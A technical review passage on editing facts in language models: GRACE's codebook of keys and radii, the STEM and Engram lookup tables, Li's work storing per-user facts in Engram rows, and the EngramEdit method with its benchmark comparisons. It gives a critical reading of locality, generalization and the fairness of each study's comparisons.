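Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, avoided all three difficulties by building the codebook after training, with entries only for edits. GRACE attaches an empty list to one layer of a finished model. Each correction adds a key, a value and a radius. The key kᵢ is the activation that enters the layer at the last token of the faulty prompt. The value vᵢ is a vector trained for 100 steps to make the model give the right answer. For a new prompt with activation h, GRACE finds the nearest key and applies the rule

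output = vᵢ if ‖h − kᵢ‖ < εᵢ, and the layer's usual output otherwise.

These records persist, so GRACE's changes count as edits even though the model's original parameters never change. Deleting a record undoes its edit. A prompt outside every record's radius gets exactly the same answer as before any edits.

GRACE adjusts its keys' radii as edits accumulate. If a new edit falls near an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius instead of adding an entry. If the answers differ, it adds a key and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

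Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on long sequences of real errors. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to a small question-answering model, its F1 score on its original task fell from 0.72 to 0.69 with GRACE and to 0.56 with ordinary finetuning. GRACE stored those edits using only 137 codebook keys. After 1,392 edits to GPT-2 XL, GRACE left perplexity on general web text about the same (15.98 before, 15.84 after), while ROME raised it to 30.28.

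GRACE did less well in the third test, where a classifier of US Supreme Court cases fell from 99% to 81% accuracy on older cases after 381 edits based on newer ones. This was still the best result in the comparison. Old and new cases are the same kind of document, so many old ones probably fell within the radius of a new key. GRACE's guarantee covers only inputs outside every radius, so its practical value depends on how well the layer's activations separate the inputs that should change from the rest.

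### Perfect locality with few rewordings

A larger radius covers more rewordings of an edited prompt but also more unrelated prompts. Hartvigsen and colleagues found this trade-off when they varied the starting radius over 3,000 edits. Later tests on larger models show how lopsided this trade-off can be. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied GRACE to two seven-billion-parameter models on ZsRE and measured locality as the share of unrelated questions whose answers stayed the same.

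| Number of edits | Efficacy, LLaMA 2 / Mistral | Generalization, LLaMA 2 / Mistral | Locality, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.16 / 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 1.00 |

By this measure GRACE is perfectly local, but its edits hardly reach beyond the exact prompt. The unedited models already scored 0.36 and 0.39 on this dataset, so a generalization score of 0.36 may include no benefit from the edit. Wang and colleagues suggest that activations at a single token are a poor measure of similar meaning, so a reworded question matches no stored key. That would explain a score near the starting level but not a score of 0.02, where some rewordings may have matched the key of a different edit.

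GRACE's low generalization also appears in recent work on newer models. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) found that after 2,000 edits on CounterFact and ZsRE, GRACE had the strongest locality among the baselines but generalized poorly to rewordings. In *LOKI* (2026), GRACE's locality stayed at 1 throughout, but the perplexity of the text it was supposed to learn rose from 1.4 to 75 in one series of edits and from 1.9 to 32 in another. Storing each edit in a single vector seems to work poorly for long passages.

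*Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (2024) offers the clearest explanation for the weak generalization. It measured distances between activations in CodeLlama, a model that writes programs. The distances from an edited request to its rewordings overlapped heavily with the distances to unrelated requests, so no fixed radius could separate the two groups. Locality also fell in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025), where successive GRACE edits to three code models lowered specificity by 0.05 to 0.19 (a drop of 1 is total collapse) and generalization by 0.42 to 0.48.

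The trade-off is not inevitable on ZsRE. Wang and colleagues' own method, WISE, stores edits in a copy of a feed-forward matrix and trains the copy to respond clearly differently to edited and unrelated questions. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA 2, it scored 0.72 on rewordings with locality still at 1.00, though its efficacy was only 0.77. Other methods keep the list of entries but change how prompts are matched to them. *HoReN* (2026) shifts the activation of a reworded prompt towards the most suitable stored key before deciding whether it matches. The editor in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) uses a separate encoder to compare whole sentences, and also checks that a question concerns the edited relation, not just the same subject. This check is meant to keep an edit from affecting other facts about its subject, which the unrelated questions in ZsRE do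 not test.

Even with better matching, an edit would not update the model's answers to related questions that depend on the edited fact. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of a model that names swine flu as the latest pandemic in the United States. A GRACE edit can change that answer to COVID, but it leaves the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic unchanged.

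## What happens when a fact is written into a table indexed by words or phrases?

GRACE applies an edit when a prompt comes close enough to a stored key, but no single radius separated rewordings from unrelated prompts. A table indexed by words or phrases needs no radius, because the lookup depends only on whether the word or phrase occurs in the text. An editor can also search for the texts that contain it. Two designs from January 2026 use such tables. STEM looks up a vector for each token, and Engram, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, looks up rows for the last two or three tokens. Such tables have since been used outside research, and Cai and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among the models that have them.

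### A vector for every token

Many current transformers have a gated feed-forward step. Two matrices process the hidden state x side by side, the model multiplies the results entry by entry, and a third matrix turns the product into the layer's contribution:

y = W_d (silu(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x).

Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, replaced W_u x with a vector that depends only on the current token t:

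y = W_d (silu(W_g x) ⊙ U[t]).

Each STEM layer has its own table U, with one row per token in the vocabulary. In most of the STEM experiments, a third of the layers were STEM layers. The row U[t] is the same wherever token t occurs, as are a Backpack's sense vectors. The other factor, the gate, depends on the text so far.

If an editor adds a vector d to a row, the layer's output in a given context changes by

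W_d (g ⊙ d), where g = silu(W_g x).

An entry of d has no effect where the matching entry of g is zero, so in principle an edit to "Spain" could affect sentences about capitals and leave sentences about beaches unchanged. But the model computes the gate g when it reaches the token, using only the text up to that point. The gate can therefore depend on the word "capital" in "The capital of Spain is", but not in "Spain's capital is", where "capital" comes after "Spain". The changed output also passes through all the later layers, so the simple guarantees of the Backpack don't apply.

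### Turning Spain into Germany

Sadhukhan and colleagues substituted one country's vectors for another's rather than computing a new vector for a new fact. Given "The capital of Spain is", the original model predicts Madrid. When they replaced Spain's vector with Germany's in every STEM layer and left the text unchanged, the prediction changed to Berlin, and the four most likely next tokens closely matched those for "The capital of Germany is". In a longer sample, the model wrote a paragraph about Berlin although the prompt named Spain. The input embedding and the ordinary feed-forward layers still received the word "Spain".

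The old and new names often differ in length, so Sadhukhan and colleagues tried several ways of fitting the new name into the old one's positions. When the new name had fewer tokens, they padded it (padding on the left worked slightly better) or repeated its tokens. For example, three tokens can fill seven positions if each appears twice and the last appears once more. When the new name had more tokens, they picked the ones that seemed to carry most of its meaning. They also tried averaging the new name's vectors and putting the average at every position of the old name, which works for any lengths.

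In their examples, replacing "United States of America" with the Czech Republic produced a paragraph about Prague, and replacing it with the United Kingdom produced one about London. Replacing "United States" with California in a prompt that asked for a country's capital produced a paragraph about Sacramento.

All of these swaps replace a whole entity. The paragraph about Prague covers its history, bridges and climate, and the method doesn't single out the relation "capital of". A CounterFact edit is much narrower. It should change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue but leave her a French actress, whereas a swap would replace her with another entity.

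Sadhukhan and colleagues say that these edits work "with high reliability and low collateral change". Their evidence for both claims is a handful of sample texts and one chart of next-token probabilities. They report no success rate, no test of other facts and no held-out loss after a swap. They also call the averaging method stable across a broad range of examples, without saying how many they tried. The demonstrations show that the vectors strongly influence which country the model writes about, but not how much else a swap changes.

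A permanent edit would probably do worse than the samples suggest. Overwriting the rows for "Spain" would affect every text that mentions the country. STEM has no single row for "United States of America", so the editor would have to overwrite the rows for "United", "States", "of" and "America". This would also affect "United Kingdom" and nearly every English text, since few lack "of".

### Looking up the last few tokens

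Engram does have rows for phrases. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, added a lookup to a few layers of a transformer. At each position, the model does the following:

1. It simplifies the recent tokens by ignoring differences such as capital letters, so "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token.
2. It takes the phrase formed by the last two tokens and the one formed by the last three. For each phrase, eight hash functions pick one row from each of eight tables. (A hash function is a fixed rule that turns a phrase into a number that looks random.)
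3. It joins the 16 rows into one vector e and computes a key k = W_K e and a value v = W_V e.
4. It compares the key with the current hidden state h to compute a gate between 0 and 1, and multiplies the value by it.
5. It adds the result to the hidden state, after a small convolution has mixed in the gated values from a few earlier positions.

The gate is

α = σ( RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(k) / √d ),

where d is the length of the list h, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and RMSNorm rescales a vector so that its typical entry has size 1. After rescaling, both vectors have length √d, so the formula is the same as σ(√d cos θ), where θ is the angle between h and k. (This ignores any learned scaling in RMSNorm.) For a model with d = 1,536, a cosine of −0.10 gives a gate of 0.02 and a cosine of 0.12 gives 0.99. A slight change in direction is therefore enough to switch the memory from almost off to almost on.

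The gate is meant to handle ambiguity. The phrase "apple is" retrieves the same rows whether it refers to the company or the fruit, and the gate can let them through in one context and suppress them in the other. When Cheng and colleagues plotted the gate in a 27-billion-parameter model, it opened at the ends of fixed expressions such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". But a gate can only scale the value up or down. If an editor wants the same phrase to produce different answers in different contexts, the later layers have to tell the contexts apart, because the memory delivers the same vector each time.

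The convolution also affects locality. In Cheng and colleagues' settings, it combines the current gated value with those from three, six and nine positions earlier, so a rewritten row can change the memory's output up to nine tokens after the phrase, even before attention carries the change further.

A less visible problem is that unrelated phrases share rows, because the tables have far fewer rows than there are possible phrases. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), which introduced the tables in LongCat-Flash-Lite, reports that collisions between two-token phrases become unusually common at certain table sizes, and advises keeping the size well away from whole multiples of the vocabulary size. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes an extreme case. Each table had about 1.73 million rows for 805 billion training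 tokens, and frequent phrases ended up in the same rows as rare ones. The lookup became so noisy that training pushed the gate towards closing, and the developers released the models without the memory. Engram's eight tables per phrase length reduce the problem, because two phrases that collide in one table will rarely collide in the others.

### Sixteen rows for one personal fact

The closest study of single edits to such a memory is *User as Engram* (Li, 2026). Li stored facts about an assistant's user, such as the name of the user's doctor, by rewriting table rows. DeepSeek had released code but no trained Engram weights, so Li trained four small models with 178 million to 1.22 billion parameters. Each model has a memory of 51.2 million parameters in two layers.

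Each fact has a trigger, which is the beginning of a sentence that the answer should complete, such as "My favorite spice is". The hash functions turn the last tokens of the trigger into about 16 row numbers in the later of the two memory layers. Li then compared three ways of choosing what to write there. The quickest needs no training: it computes the rows whose value points towards the answer's embedding. Another takes 15 gradient steps for each fact separately. The last trains all the rows for one user together, sampling a fact at each step. With 100 facts in the 339-million-parameter model, the right answer came first for 6%, 38% and 68% of the facts, respectively. (Most of these tests count only the first token of the answer.)

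Training the rows also opens the gate at the trigger. The gate there was about 0.02 before writing, so the memory contributed almost nothing, and 0.99 afterwards, while at the other positions it stayed at about 0.04. This is possible because the key and the value come from the same rows, so training can turn the key towards the hidden state that the trigger produces. For the same reason, the gate offers little independent protection. Li's training never includes a sentence in which the trigger occurs but the gate should stay closed.

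At the trigger, the hidden state changes almost exactly in the direction of the value computed from the new rows, with a cosine of 0.999. The rows are easy to locate, but a person who inspects them will not find the answer spelled out. The value's cosine with the answer's embedding is 0.59 for the untrained method and between 0.16 and 0.18 for the trained methods, which recall far more.

Recall also depends on which layer's memory is edited. The 1.22-billion-parameter model, which has memory in layers 2 and 11 of 20, recalled all 16 test facts after they were written to layer 11, but only a quarter of them after the same number of training steps in layer 2. In the 625-million-parameter model, recall fell from 100% to 31% when the edits went into the earlier layer. Li attributes this to later layers reworking an early change until little of it is left. More training steps might have narrowed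 the gap. Placing memory later helps these edits but can hurt the model's general performance. In a 12-layer model with a single lookup, Cheng and colleagues got the best predictions by placing it in layer 2, and performance declined as they moved it deeper.

### Why the other positions did not change

For all 16 facts in this test, Li compared the hidden states at every layer and position before and after writing. They were exactly the same everywhere except at the trigger. A LoRA adapter trained on the same single fact changed the hidden state at every position in every layer, even for the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is".

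The zero follows from the design. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so an edit cannot change which rows the model reads. Barring collisions, the model reads unedited rows at any position where the last two or three tokens differ from the trigger's. Attention passes information only forward, so a change at the trigger cannot affect earlier text. Li makes the related point that the locality comes from the addressing, not the gate.

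This also means the zero confirms only that the text before a trigger stays the same, which the architecture already guarantees. Li's triggers are sentence beginnings, so the trigger is the last thing the model reads before it answers. If more text followed, attention in later layers would carry the change forward, and the result could not be exactly zero at every layer. The test therefore doesn't measure how the edit affects the rest of a conversation after the trigger. In an earlier test on DeepSeek's untrained demonstration code, writing to one trigger's rows moved the hidden state by 117 at the trigger and by 0.65 on average elsewhere.

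Ordinary text is a better test. Li wrote the facts of 20 invented users, one user at a time, into the 1.22-billion-parameter model and measured the loss on held-out text from its pretraining corpus. The loss rose by 0.00005 bits per byte from 0.730, an increase of 0.007%. This is within the middle limit that Hewitt and colleagues set for Backpack edits (0.01%) but above the strictest (0.001%).

Li's abstract says that the edits leave unrelated text "mathematically untouched". Collisions make this doubtful. The synthetic users have 34 facts each, and each of the 16 tables has about 50,000 rows, so a user's facts occupy up to 34 rows in every table. If the hash functions spread phrases evenly, an unrelated position has a chance of

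16 × 34 / 50,000 ≈ 1.1%

of reading at least one rewritten row, and about two thirds of passages a hundred tokens long will contain such a position. What the loss shows is that these accidental reads do very little harm on average. One likely reason is that a collision usually replaces only one of the 16 rows that the model joins together.

### How fair is the comparison with LoRA?

Li reports that LoRA adds about 33,000 times as much loss on unrelated text as the table rows do. A separate rank-64 adapter for each user raised the loss by 1.784 bits per byte in the main run and by 1.698 on average over three runs, while the table rows raised it by 0.00005. The increase for individual users' adapters ranged from 0.44 to 3.74. LoRA clearly raises the loss more, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the adapters.

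The loss more than tripled, rising by 1.784 from 0.730. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment with medical questions, LoRA raised the loss by only about 6%. Li argues that the damage comes from how LoRA stores facts and not from how the adapters were tuned, but other results in the same study suggest that the tuning contributed. An adapter of rank 8 was large enough to recall 100 facts perfectly, so rank 64 was far more than the task needed. Another adapter, which Li trained on the same model for a different purpose, raised the loss by 0.386 at rank 16 and by 2.7 times as much at rank 64. Hewitt and colleagues stopped training their baselines when the loss reached a set limit, and a similar rule here would have made the comparison much more informative.

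The harm users would notice also depended on the model. Li asked indirect questions, which require some reasoning about a stored fact, such as working out an age from a year of birth. On the 1.22-billion-parameter model, which was not trained to follow instructions, the LoRA adapters lowered the score by 13.3 percentage points and made 85% of users worse off. On four instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, they raised the average score by 8.8 to 21.7 points, and at most 20% of users were worse off. None of these four models has an Engram memory, so there is no matching result for table rows.

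The facts are invented, so the models had never seen them. Li presents this as the opposite of knowledge editing, because the aim is to add new facts rather than replace known ones. The comparison doesn't include a fact editor such as ROME or MEMIT, or a CounterFact test. As with the TriviaQA facts in the product-key experiments, success at adding facts may not carry over to replacing them.

The rows alone also do poorly on indirect questions, answering 23% correctly. Li therefore combined each user's rows with one shared LoRA adapter, trained on other users to reason about facts supplied in the prompt. Over three runs, the combination answered 41% of the indirect questions correctly, compared with 7% for the separate adapters. No user did worse with the combination than with the original model. But the shared adapter raised the loss on unrelated text by 0.385 bits per byte, an increase of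 more than half. The facts are still stored as local edits, but the adapter that helps the model use them affects it broadly, although this damage does not grow as users add facts.

### Other sentences with the same ending

The average loss can be low even if the model makes errors in the few texts that contain a trigger. The memory lookup uses at most the last three tokens, which are often too few to identify a fact. For example, if each word is one token, "The capital of Mauritius is" and "The president of Mauritius is" both end in the tokens "of Mauritius is", so the model reads the same 16 rows for both. If an editor writes "Port Louis" into those rows, only the gate and the later layers can stop the model from naming Port Louis as president.

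The trigger determines which mistakes are likely. A trigger that ends with the subject's name can interfere with other facts about that subject. Li's triggers end just before the answer, so they tend to capture the relation but not the subject. For instance, the trigger "My doctor's name is Dr." ends in the same tokens as "My neighbour's name is Dr.", so the model may give the neighbour the doctor's surname. Li reports no hard negatives of this type.

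When two facts had the same trigger in Li's table, the later write replaced the earlier one. Recall for the first user's facts was 66%, and it was still 64% after Li added two sets of company facts with different wording to the same table. Li then added a second user's facts, which began with the same phrases as the first user's. Recall for the first user's facts fell to 8%, while recall for the second user's facts was 67%.

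To fix this, Li keeps each user's rows outside the model. A server copies them into the table when a request arrives, runs the model, and puts the original rows back. In a test with many users, the model gave another user's answer in 46% of the relevant cases when everybody's rows were in the table at once, and in 6% with the server. Li attributes the remaining 6% (7 of 114 cases) to users who happened to have the same answer. This solves the problem for personal facts, because each request comes from a known user. It would not help with two facts about Mauritius that belong in the same general-purpose model.

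### Rewordings that miss the rows

The short address causes the opposite problem when someone words a question differently. Li wrote four facts into the smallest model, each at one trigger, and tested each with five phrasings. The right answer came first in 10 of the 20 cases, but one phrasing of each fact was the trigger itself. Without those, the right answer came first in 6 of 16 cases (38%). The table gives a selection.

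| Trigger | Reworded prompt | Same ending | Rank of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| My doctor's name is Dr. | My GP is Dr. | is Dr. | 1 |
| My doctor's name is Dr. | Who is my doctor? Dr. | Dr. | 55 |
| Stark Industries headquarters is in | The Stark headquarters is in | headquarters is in | 1 |
| Stark Industries headquarters is in | Stark HQ is in | is in | 1,950 |
| My favorite spice is | My preferred spice is | spice is | 33 |
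| My favorite spice is | I love the spice | none | 1,400 |
| Globex office hours start at | Globex's day begins at | at | 1 |

If the tokenizer splits "Dr." into "Dr" and a full stop, four of the 16 rewordings end in the same three tokens as their trigger, and all four succeeded. Only two of the other 12 did. Both concern the opening hours of Globex and share only the word "at" with the trigger, so the model could have read the phrase's rows only by collision. It may have produced a common opening time instead. "Stark HQ is in" shares two tokens with its trigger, and therefore half of the rows, but it failed. This limits generalization but helps locality, since "is in" occurs in many sentences about other places.

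The successful edits can also affect prompts they shouldn't, though. The edit works for "My GP is Dr." because the rows belong to "is Dr.", so the model would also read them in "My dentist is Dr."

Writing the fact again under all five phrasings ranked the right answer first every time, but took five times the work. In a larger test with 16 facts and four rewordings each, this approach reached 96.9%, while the best system that searched for the fact and put it in the prompt reached 75.0%. The comparison favors the table because Li had written the facts under those same rewordings in advance. With the original wording, the search was nearly perfect, while the table had a recall of 68%. The method can cover any phrasing an editor thinks of beforehand, but there is no reason from these results to expect it to cover others.

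### Questions that need two facts

Li also stored 63 pairs of linked facts, such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", and asked questions that need both, such as where the user's doctor works. When asked for the individual facts directly, the model gave 99.2% of them correctly.

Of the 63 questions, 32 ended in the same words as the second fact's trigger, and the model answered 29 of these correctly (90.6%). The other 31 required it to link the doctor to Patel and Patel to Globex. It answered 4 of those correctly (12.9%), and Li attributes most of the 4 to chance matches in wording.

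The 90.6% is therefore not evidence of reasoning, because the model only had to read the rows for the last few words and could skip the first fact. The result also raises a concern about locality. If a question about the user's doctor can bring up a fact stored about Patel because the endings match, a question about the user's sister with the same ending might bring up Globex too. Li didn't test this.

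As with the missed rewordings, the failure occurs because the question doesn't contain the phrase that triggers the second fact. Li suggests training models to write out a stored fact before reasoning about it, so that their own text supplies the missing phrase. When the model that Cai and colleagues edited reasons step by step, its text also supplies the missing phrase.

### A thousand facts for one user

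Recall also falls as one user's facts accumulate. When all the rows were trained together in the 339-million-parameter model, the right answer ranked first for 68% of 100 facts but only 35% of 1,000. Neither a larger network nor more training steps helped. The 1.22-billion-parameter model reached 28% at 1,000 facts, and recall in the 625-million-parameter model levelled off at about 34.5% as training continued. The decline also occurs without a table, as recall with a rank-64 LoRA adapter dropped to 38%.

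Each fact is easy to store by itself. When Li gave every fact its own rows, recall in the best models stayed at 98% or higher for up to 1,000 facts. Problems arise when the facts have to coexist. Li attributes them to interference between rows that the model reads in the same pass, and rules out hash collisions because less than 1% of the table was in use.

Facts can still share rows in an almost empty table. Two triggers that end in the same two or three tokens always lead to the same rows, and a thousand facts built from sentence templates are likely to include many such pairs. Li's training procedure allows for this by starting each shared row at the average of what its facts require. If the facts need different answers, no single row value can satisfy them all, and the editor has to find the best compromise. Cai and colleagues built their editor around calculating that compromise.

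## Can thousands of facts be edited when they share table entries?

Li's problems with rewordings and shared endings get harder to manage as edits accumulate. Suppose an editor wants to change both Alex's employer and address. "The employer of Alex is" and "The lab that employs Alex is" lead to different rows, so the first edit has to cover both. But "The address of Alex is" leads to the same "of Alex" row as "The employer of Alex is", and the second edit may need to change that row differently.

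Cai and colleagues designed EngramEdit (published October 2026) to find one set of changes that works as well as possible for all the wordings and all the edits. They applied up to 5,000 edits to a single model, which appears to be the largest test so far of fact editing in such a table.

### A table that feeds the first layer

The model was LongCat-Flash-Lite, which looks up the phrases formed by the last two, three and four tokens at each position. Each phrase length has four hashed tables, so the lookup returns twelve vectors, which the model averages with the current token's embedding. As *FactorEngram* (2026) points out, these tables only augment the input embeddings and have no gate like the one in Cheng and colleagues' Engram. Adding a vector to a phrase's row therefore shifts the input by the same amount wherever the phrase occurs, although later layers can respond differently in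 each text.

EngramEdit leaves the hashed rows unchanged. It stores a separate vector for each exact phrase and adds that vector whenever the phrase occurs, so other phrases that share a hashed row are unaffected. This protection comes from the editor rather than the model. GRACE similarly attaches a list of corrections to a finished model, but it measures distances instead of matching exact phrases. After 5,000 edits, EngramEdit's list has 22,778 vectors of 3,072 numbers each, or about 70 million numbers in total, equal to 0.1% of the model's parameters. Storing these vectors doesn't require a model with its own n-gram table, but Cai and colleagues did not try the method on a model without one.

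### One target for five wordings

EngramEdit changes only the rows that the model reads at the last token of the subject's name. Three phrases ending at that token determine which rows these are, so words after the name make no difference. EngramEdit first instructs the model to reword the edit prompt four times, varying the words just before the name. If the name has four or more tokens, all three phrases lie inside it, and the model reads the same rows for every wording.

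The editor then looks for a single vector δ that produces the new answer for all five wordings when added to the memory output at that position. It adjusts δ in at most 25 gradient steps to lower the average of −log p for the new answer, testing each wording alone and after five other openings. A penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions after "[subject] is a", and δ may be at most 32 times as long as the original memory vector. ROME and MEMIT find their targets in much the same way, but inside a later layer.

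### Dividing the change among the rows

The next step is to find row changes that add up to δ. Let A be a table of zeros and ones with a line for each wording and a column for each phrase, where a one means that the wording reads the phrase's row. Each line of B contains the δ that the wording needs, and each line uⱼ of U is the change to one phrase's row. Ideally AU would equal B. EngramEdit minimizes

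‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²,

where ‖ ‖² stands for the sum of squared entries. The first term measures how far the wordings are from their targets, and the second penalizes large changes. Since every λⱼ is positive, there is exactly one solution:

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB,

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of the penalties. Many combinations of row changes can have the same effect on the edited wordings, and this solution has the smallest total penalty among them.

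Penalties are higher for short phrases and for phrases that are common in English Wikipedia. With the default settings, they range from 0.06 for a rare four-token phrase to 0.86 for the most common two-token phrases. Length matters because any text that contains "employer of Alex" also contains "of Alex", so the model looks up the shorter phrase's row at least as often.

Suppose one wording reads a rare row with a penalty of 0.1 and a common row with a penalty of 1, and the memory output has to change by 1. (A single number stands in for the 3,072 here.) The editor minimizes

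(u₁ + u₂ − 1)² + 0.1u₁² + u₂².

The solution is u₁ = 0.833 for the rare row and u₂ = 0.083 for the common one. The rare row therefore changes ten times as much, and the two changes together reach 0.917 of the target. The editor leaves the remaining gap because closing it would require larger changes.

If a second fact needs a change of −1 and reads the same common row plus a rare row of its own, the opposing changes to the common row cancel out. Only the rare rows change, by 0.909 and −0.909. But if both facts read exactly the same rows, they must get the same change. That change is slightly smaller than the average of their targets, or zero in this case because the targets average to zero.

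EngramEdit solves these equations in batches of 100 facts, or roughly 460 phrases. Each batch starts from the model already edited by the previous batches.

### How much does the bound promise?

The ceiling on the average squared change for unrelated text, s · Σ pⱼ‖uⱼ‖², holds for any row changes. For the changes that EngramEdit chooses, Cai and colleagues derive a second ceiling:

s · max(pⱼ/λⱼ) · ‖B‖².

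The objective equals ‖B‖² when no row changes, so the total penalty Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖² at the best solution is at most ‖B‖². A larger λⱼ therefore puts a tighter limit on the change uⱼ, which is why λⱼ should be large where pⱼ, the chance that unrelated text reads the row, is large.

In the first example above, suppose unrelated text reads the rare row at one position in 10,000 and the common row at one in 100. The original ceiling is then 0.00028 and the second is 0.02, 72 times looser. The second ceiling also grows with the number of edits in the batch, because ‖B‖² adds up the targets for all wordings of all facts. The second ceiling justifies heavier penalties on common phrases, but it doesn't guarantee that thousands of edits will have little effect.

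Both ceilings assume that the memory output is a plain sum of rows. LongCat-Flash-Lite comes close enough because its output is an average, which is a sum divided by a fixed number. In a gated memory, changing a row can also open the gate and let through much more than the change itself. For gated models, Cai and colleagues propose either optimizing the row changes with gradients or using a linear approximation around the current rows, but they tested neither. The approximation looks risky because Li's successful edits moved the gate from almost closed to almost open, far outside the range where a straight line would fit. *Think Twice* reports that the average gate in the Metis-1.6 models was at most 0.0141 after training, so an editor would face the same problem there.

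Newer models process their tables in more complicated ways. *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026) describes a Qwen4 model with 20.5 billion parameters in an n-gram table. The model reads 16 rows of the table at each position and feeds the result into attention, so results from LongCat-Flash-Lite may not carry over to it.

### Results after 2,000 edits

Cai and colleagues compared EngramEdit with seven baselines of two kinds. Five change the model's experts, the small networks in its feed-forward steps, in a single layer. The most specialized of these, MoEEdit, solves for changes restricted to directions that a sample of Wikipedia text does not use. The other two finetune the memory directly, either for the phrases at the last token of the subject or for the phrases at every token of the prompt. Each cell in the table gives efficacy, generalization and specificity, in that order.

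| Method | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 / 11.2 / 86.8 | 36.9 / 36.5 / 41.6 |
| Finetuning of experts | 94.9 / 63.6 / 43.8 | 76.7 / 76.8 / 43.1 |
| Finetuning of experts with a size limit | 15.3 / 12.5 / 83.3 | 58.0 / 54.4 / 45.8 |
| AdaLoRA | 61.1 / 27.5 / 51.1 | 70.9 / 64.7 / 46.8 |
| UnKE | 84.5 / 58.0 / 47.5 | 86.9 / 79.0 / 49.9 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 / 67.1 / 63.5 | 85.1 / 78.7 / 44.4 |
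| Memory finetuning, subject | 99.0 / 59.1 / 85.2 | 66.9 / 56.5 / 36.9 |
| Memory finetuning, all tokens | 93.9 / 40.7 / 66.6 | 62.8 / 51.3 / 33.7 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 / 97.0 / 85.2 | 97.3 / 93.7 / 38.3 |

On CounterFact, EngramEdit lost 1.6 points of specificity and MoEEdit lost 23.3. Simple memory finetuning at the subject had the same specificity as EngramEdit, so EngramEdit's more elaborate method did not improve locality on this test. It did improve generalization, from 59.1 to 97.0.

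Memory finetuning at all tokens scored much lower on specificity, at 66.6. It changes the rows for phrases like "tongue of", which occur in many other prompts. Unlike the other two memory methods, it also writes into the hashed tables themselves, so collisions may explain part of the lower score. No experiment separates the two causes, and how well EngramEdit would do if it wrote into the hashed tables is also unknown.

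The comparison omits some obvious alternatives. Cai and colleagues excluded AlphaEdit because its rule does not specify how to divide a change among experts. They also did not test GRACE, which stores its edits in a similar way, or putting the new facts into the prompt, which did best in Cohen and colleagues' tests. All the results come from one model, and there seems to be no independent replication.

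### Rewordings matter more than penalties

Most of the gain in generalization on CounterFact comes from the generated rewordings. EngramEdit scored 75.0 without them, 95.2 with two and 97.0 with four, and more than four hardly helped. When simple memory finetuning at the subject used the same four rewordings, its score rose from 59.1 to 90.7. On ZsRE, though, simple memory finetuning reached only 64.2 with the rewordings, while EngramEdit reached 93.7, so how an editor uses them can matter a lot. MoEEdit got worse on both benchmarks when it trained on the rewordings.

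Efficacy also depended on solving for all wordings together. When Cai and colleagues solved for each wording separately, efficacy fell from 99.5 to about 75 on CounterFact and from 97.3 to 57.4 on ZsRE.

By comparison, the penalty on common phrases had little effect. Setting it to zero lowered CounterFact specificity only from 85.2 to 84.7, a change smaller than the margin of error on either score. The penalty can even reduce generalization when the editor has only one wording to work from. In that case, Cai and colleagues measured 75.0 with the penalty and 81.5 without it, probably because the penalty moves the change to longer phrases, which other wordings are less likely to contain.

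The choice of phrase lengths had a much larger effect on locality:

| Phrase lengths edited (tokens) | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 87.4 |
| 3 | 90.3 | 83.2 | 86.6 |
| 3 and 4 | 90.5 | 83.2 | 86.7 |
| 2 | 98.3 | 96.4 | 84.5 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 74.6 |

Adding single tokens lowered specificity by 10.6 points and brought no benefit, even though the single tokens received penalties too. Longer phrases protect other text better but miss more rewordings. They can also miss the edit prompt itself, probably because a short name at the start of a prompt has too few tokens before it to form a four-token phrase.

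### Why ZsRE specificity can rise

On ZsRE, specificity rose after editing for five baselines and fell by 3.3 points for EngramEdit. On this benchmark, answers that go from wrong to right can offset answers that go from right to wrong. If a model answers 42 of 100 questions correctly and an edit breaks 3 of those answers but fixes 11 others, specificity rises to 50 even though the edit changed 14 outcomes.

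Cai and colleagues counted both kinds of change for seven methods, using a separate run for EngramEdit. The last column gives the answers that became wrong as a share of the 41.5% that were right before editing.

| Method | Right to wrong (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Net change (points) | Right answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning of experts with a size limit | 0.62 | 4.84 | +4.2 | 1.5 |
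| AdaLoRA | 2.25 | 7.51 | +5.3 | 5.4 |
| UnKE | 2.95 | 11.26 | +8.3 | 7.1 |
| MoEEdit | 2.30 | 5.14 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Memory finetuning, subject | 5.06 | 0.40 | −4.7 | 12.2 |
| Memory finetuning, all tokens | 9.67 | 1.84 | −7.8 | 23.3 |
| EngramEdit | 5.25 | 0.92 | −4.3 | 12.6 |

The baselines rise above their starting point because of the corrections. Learning thousands of true answers to short questions may have made the model better at answering short questions in general, so specificity alone can't show that these methods preserve knowledge better.

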